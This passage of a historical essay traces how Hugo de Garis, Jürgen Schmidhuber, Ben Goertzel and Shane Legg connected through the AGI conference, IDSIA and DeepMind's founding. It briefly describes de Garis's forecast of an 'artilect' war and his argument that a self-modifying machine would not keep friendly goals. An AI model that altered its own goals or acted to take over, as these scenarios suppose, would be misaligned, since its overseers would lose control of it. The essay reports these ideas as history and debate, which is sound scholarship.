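The records are patchy, but nothing in them suggests that a Bay Area donor or company paid for either man's main work. De Garis's funding also shows little about the origin of his warning, because he wrote it before ATR, Starlab or the Chinese grant paid for anything, and their money was for an artificial brain.

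### Who took the ideas up

*Wired*, the San Francisco technology magazine, published an interview with de Garis on 28 August 1997, and the programmer Hal Finney summarised it for the extropians' mailing list the same day. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) compared de Garis with Hans Moravec, a roboticist in Pittsburgh who had also written about intelligent machines leaving the Earth. Moravec thought that machines in space would leave the Earth alone for some time while their skills matured, whereas de Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists into space and try to destroy them. Finney added that de Garis was still working on a million-neuron "milli-brain" and had "a ways to go before his machines take over".

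The extropians found de Garis's forecast familiar except for the war. They came across him again in June 2000, when the Discovery Channel showed a film about him. In a post headed *Hugo de Garis*, one member complained about the film's skulls and nuclear explosions and found the comparison of intelligence to a bomb "rather disturbing". These posts show that members of the list knew about de Garis, but they are not evidence that he took part in their discussions.

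De Garis had closer contact with Goertzel, who lived in Maryland. In the profile, written in about 2001, Goertzel says he knew de Garis "a little". Goertzel admired de Garis's hardware but doubted the war he predicted. In June 2006 de Garis joined the advisory board of Novamente, Goertzel's AI company. Goertzel later became a research professor at Xiamen, and according to Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012), the two edited a special issue of an academic journal on artificial brains.

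Goertzel was also in touch with Schmidhuber's group. In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative, so he emailed friends for a better one. He says in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later discovered that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase earlier. The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Schmidhuber contributed two chapters, one of them a version of the Gödel machine paper, and Goertzel and Legg are among the 13 people he thanks for comments.

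Goertzel then started a conference, as he describes in Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. In 2006 he and a colleague, Bruce Klein, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and paid for it out of their own limited savings so that researchers could come free. Goertzel found that many AI researchers were interested in human-level machines but kept quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and its website hosts de Garis's paper on the artilect war. Goertzel wanted the meetings to be open to every approach, so the presence of work by both Schmidhuber and de Garis there doesn't mean that they, or the organisers, agreed.

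The conference met in Lugano, where Schmidhuber was based, in 2010 and on Google's Bay Area campus in Mountain View in 2011. The 2011 proceedings included Steunebrink and Schmidhuber's first paper on building a Gödel machine. At about the same time, XiXiDu interviewed both Schmidhuber and Legg in *XiXiDu’s AI Risk Interview Series* for LessWrong, a discussion site with close ties to the Singularity Institute. From 2013, researchers at MIRI published analyses of why such a machine would have difficulty establishing that its successor could be trusted, and Steunebrink worked with them. Ten years after the first version of the Gödel machine paper, the machine was a standard example in Berkeley, used mainly to illustrate a problem.

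### Shane Legg's route to DeepMind

Legg took some of the interests of Schmidhuber's laboratory into a company that became far larger than any of these groups. He wrote his master's thesis in Auckland on the theory of prediction that underlies Hutter's AIXI, then worked in software for some years before moving to IDSIA for his doctorate.

Legg defended his thesis in Lugano on 17 June 2008. USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), the university's announcement of the defence, lists Hutter as his adviser and Schmidhuber as co-adviser. The thesis was about AIXI and what such theoretical machines can show about superintelligence. Legg also proved two limits that bear on the Gödel machine. An algorithm that predicts extremely well across a wide range of sequences has to be complex. Such algorithms exist, but because of Gödel incompleteness, nobody can prove that a particular algorithm is one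 of them. A Gödel machine could still try to prove something narrower, such as that a new predictor will do better on the inputs it expects during its own lifetime.

After his doctorate Legg worked on finance and then joined a neuroscience unit at University College London. In May 2024 he returned to Lugano to receive USI's first alumni award. The university's report of the event (USI, 2024) says he described his research at IDSIA and then a "chance meeting" with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman that led to DeepMind, which the three founded in London in 2010. On a Google DeepMind podcast, the presenter recalls that people who talked about AGI in the early days were, in Legg's words, the "lunatic fringe". This agrees with Goertzel's memory of researchers who hid their interest. It also helps to explain why the same few names keep turning up, since the few people willing to discuss AGI openly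 would soon find each other, wherever they got the idea.

USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) names three members of DeepMind besides Legg who had been in Schmidhuber's group: Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul. IDSIA's *Google acquires the AI company DeepMind* calls Wierstra the company's fourth member, and describes Legg as a doctoral student in Schmidhuber's group without mentioning Hutter. Schmidhuber praised Legg for combining business flair with a knowledge of deep learning, although Legg's thesis was mostly not about deep learning.

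IDSIA supplied DeepMind with people who took very intelligent machines seriously, some of them experts in neural networks, but the company did not grow out of the Gödel machine. The program that made DeepMind's name used a neural network and a version of Q-learning to learn Atari games by trial and error, without proving anything about itself.

DeepMind's early money also came partly from the Bay Area. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference in San Francisco, and the investor Peter Thiel, then a major donor to the institute, became one of DeepMind's first backers. Google, whose headquarters are in Mountain View, bought the company in January 2014.

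### De Garis's quarrel with the transhumanists

De Garis was falling out with this network while Legg was building a company with its help. In August 2012 he attacked American transhumanists, and the Singularity Institute in particular, in an essay on the website of the transhumanist magazine *Humanity Plus*. 33rd Square quotes him as calling it "ridiculous" and "intellectually contemptible" to think that people could make an artilect friendly and keep it friendly through all its later changes to itself. He had given most of his reasons before, including the unpredictability of evolved machines.

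The essay added the argument that cosmic rays would damage molecule-sized circuits and so change a friendly machine's goals by accident. This is one of his weaker points, because engineers already protect computers against such errors. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of its goals and follows the majority, and each copy has a one in a million chance of damage between checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that two copies fail together is about three in a trillion. Copies don't protect against changes the machine makes deliberately, which were the subject of his original warning.

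De Garis complained that transhumanists in general thought too small. They hoped to augment people, while he expected machines to "drown" them. He calculated that a cubic millimetre of sand could out-compute a brain a quintillion (10¹⁸) times over. The figure rests on the same assumptions as his handheld artilect, so heat is just as much of an obstacle.

De Garis criticized the institute even though its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, shared his fear that a self-improving machine might kill everyone. Yudkowsky wanted research on friendly AI to prevent this, but de Garis thought research could not help because no goal given to such a machine would last.

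The quarrel was only a partial break. The transhumanists' own magazine published the attack, and IEET, an American institute with transhumanist roots, ran an interview with de Garis and Goertzel, apparently in 2014.

By then de Garis had left AI research. Danaylov reports that after retiring in 2010, de Garis studied advanced mathematics and physics and put free lectures on YouTube. He was also advising on a Hollywood film about species dominance, and believed the issue would be mainstream by 2014. Worry about AI did become mainstream about a decade later, but few politicians or pollsters now use his terms "artilect", "Cosmist" and "Terran".

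Few researchers built on de Garis's engineering. His hardware relied on a discontinued chip, and the neural networks that later succeeded mostly learned by gradient descent instead of evolution. Schmidhuber remained active in research and had current and former students across the field, and in 2025 and 2026 several research groups named their systems after the Gödel machine.

### Independent origins or one network

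The case for independent origins is strong for the years up to 1990. Schmidhuber, a student in Munich, and de Garis, a student in Brussels, each took up the question of self-improving machines without help from the groups that later formed in California. This suggests that the question arises naturally from thinking about computers and isn't just a local fashion. But Good had already published the idea, so their work is weaker evidence of this than if each had invented it separately.

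Documented contacts became regular only in the early 2000s, mostly through Goertzel in Maryland, with the Bay Area joining later. The evidence for an international network from the mid-1990s is weak. It consists of one researcher, Felix Gers, moving from Kyoto to IDSIA, and the extropians' interest in 1997, which involved reading rather than collaboration. Private letters or emails could show that regular contact began earlier.

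The network also never became a school of thought. Schmidhuber's followers write programs and prove theorems, while de Garis asked philosophers and politicians to prepare for a war. Schmidhuber and de Garis don't appear to have written anything together. Gers worked closely with both, but his best-known work at IDSIA was the "forget gate", which lets a long short-term memory network discard information it no longer needs.
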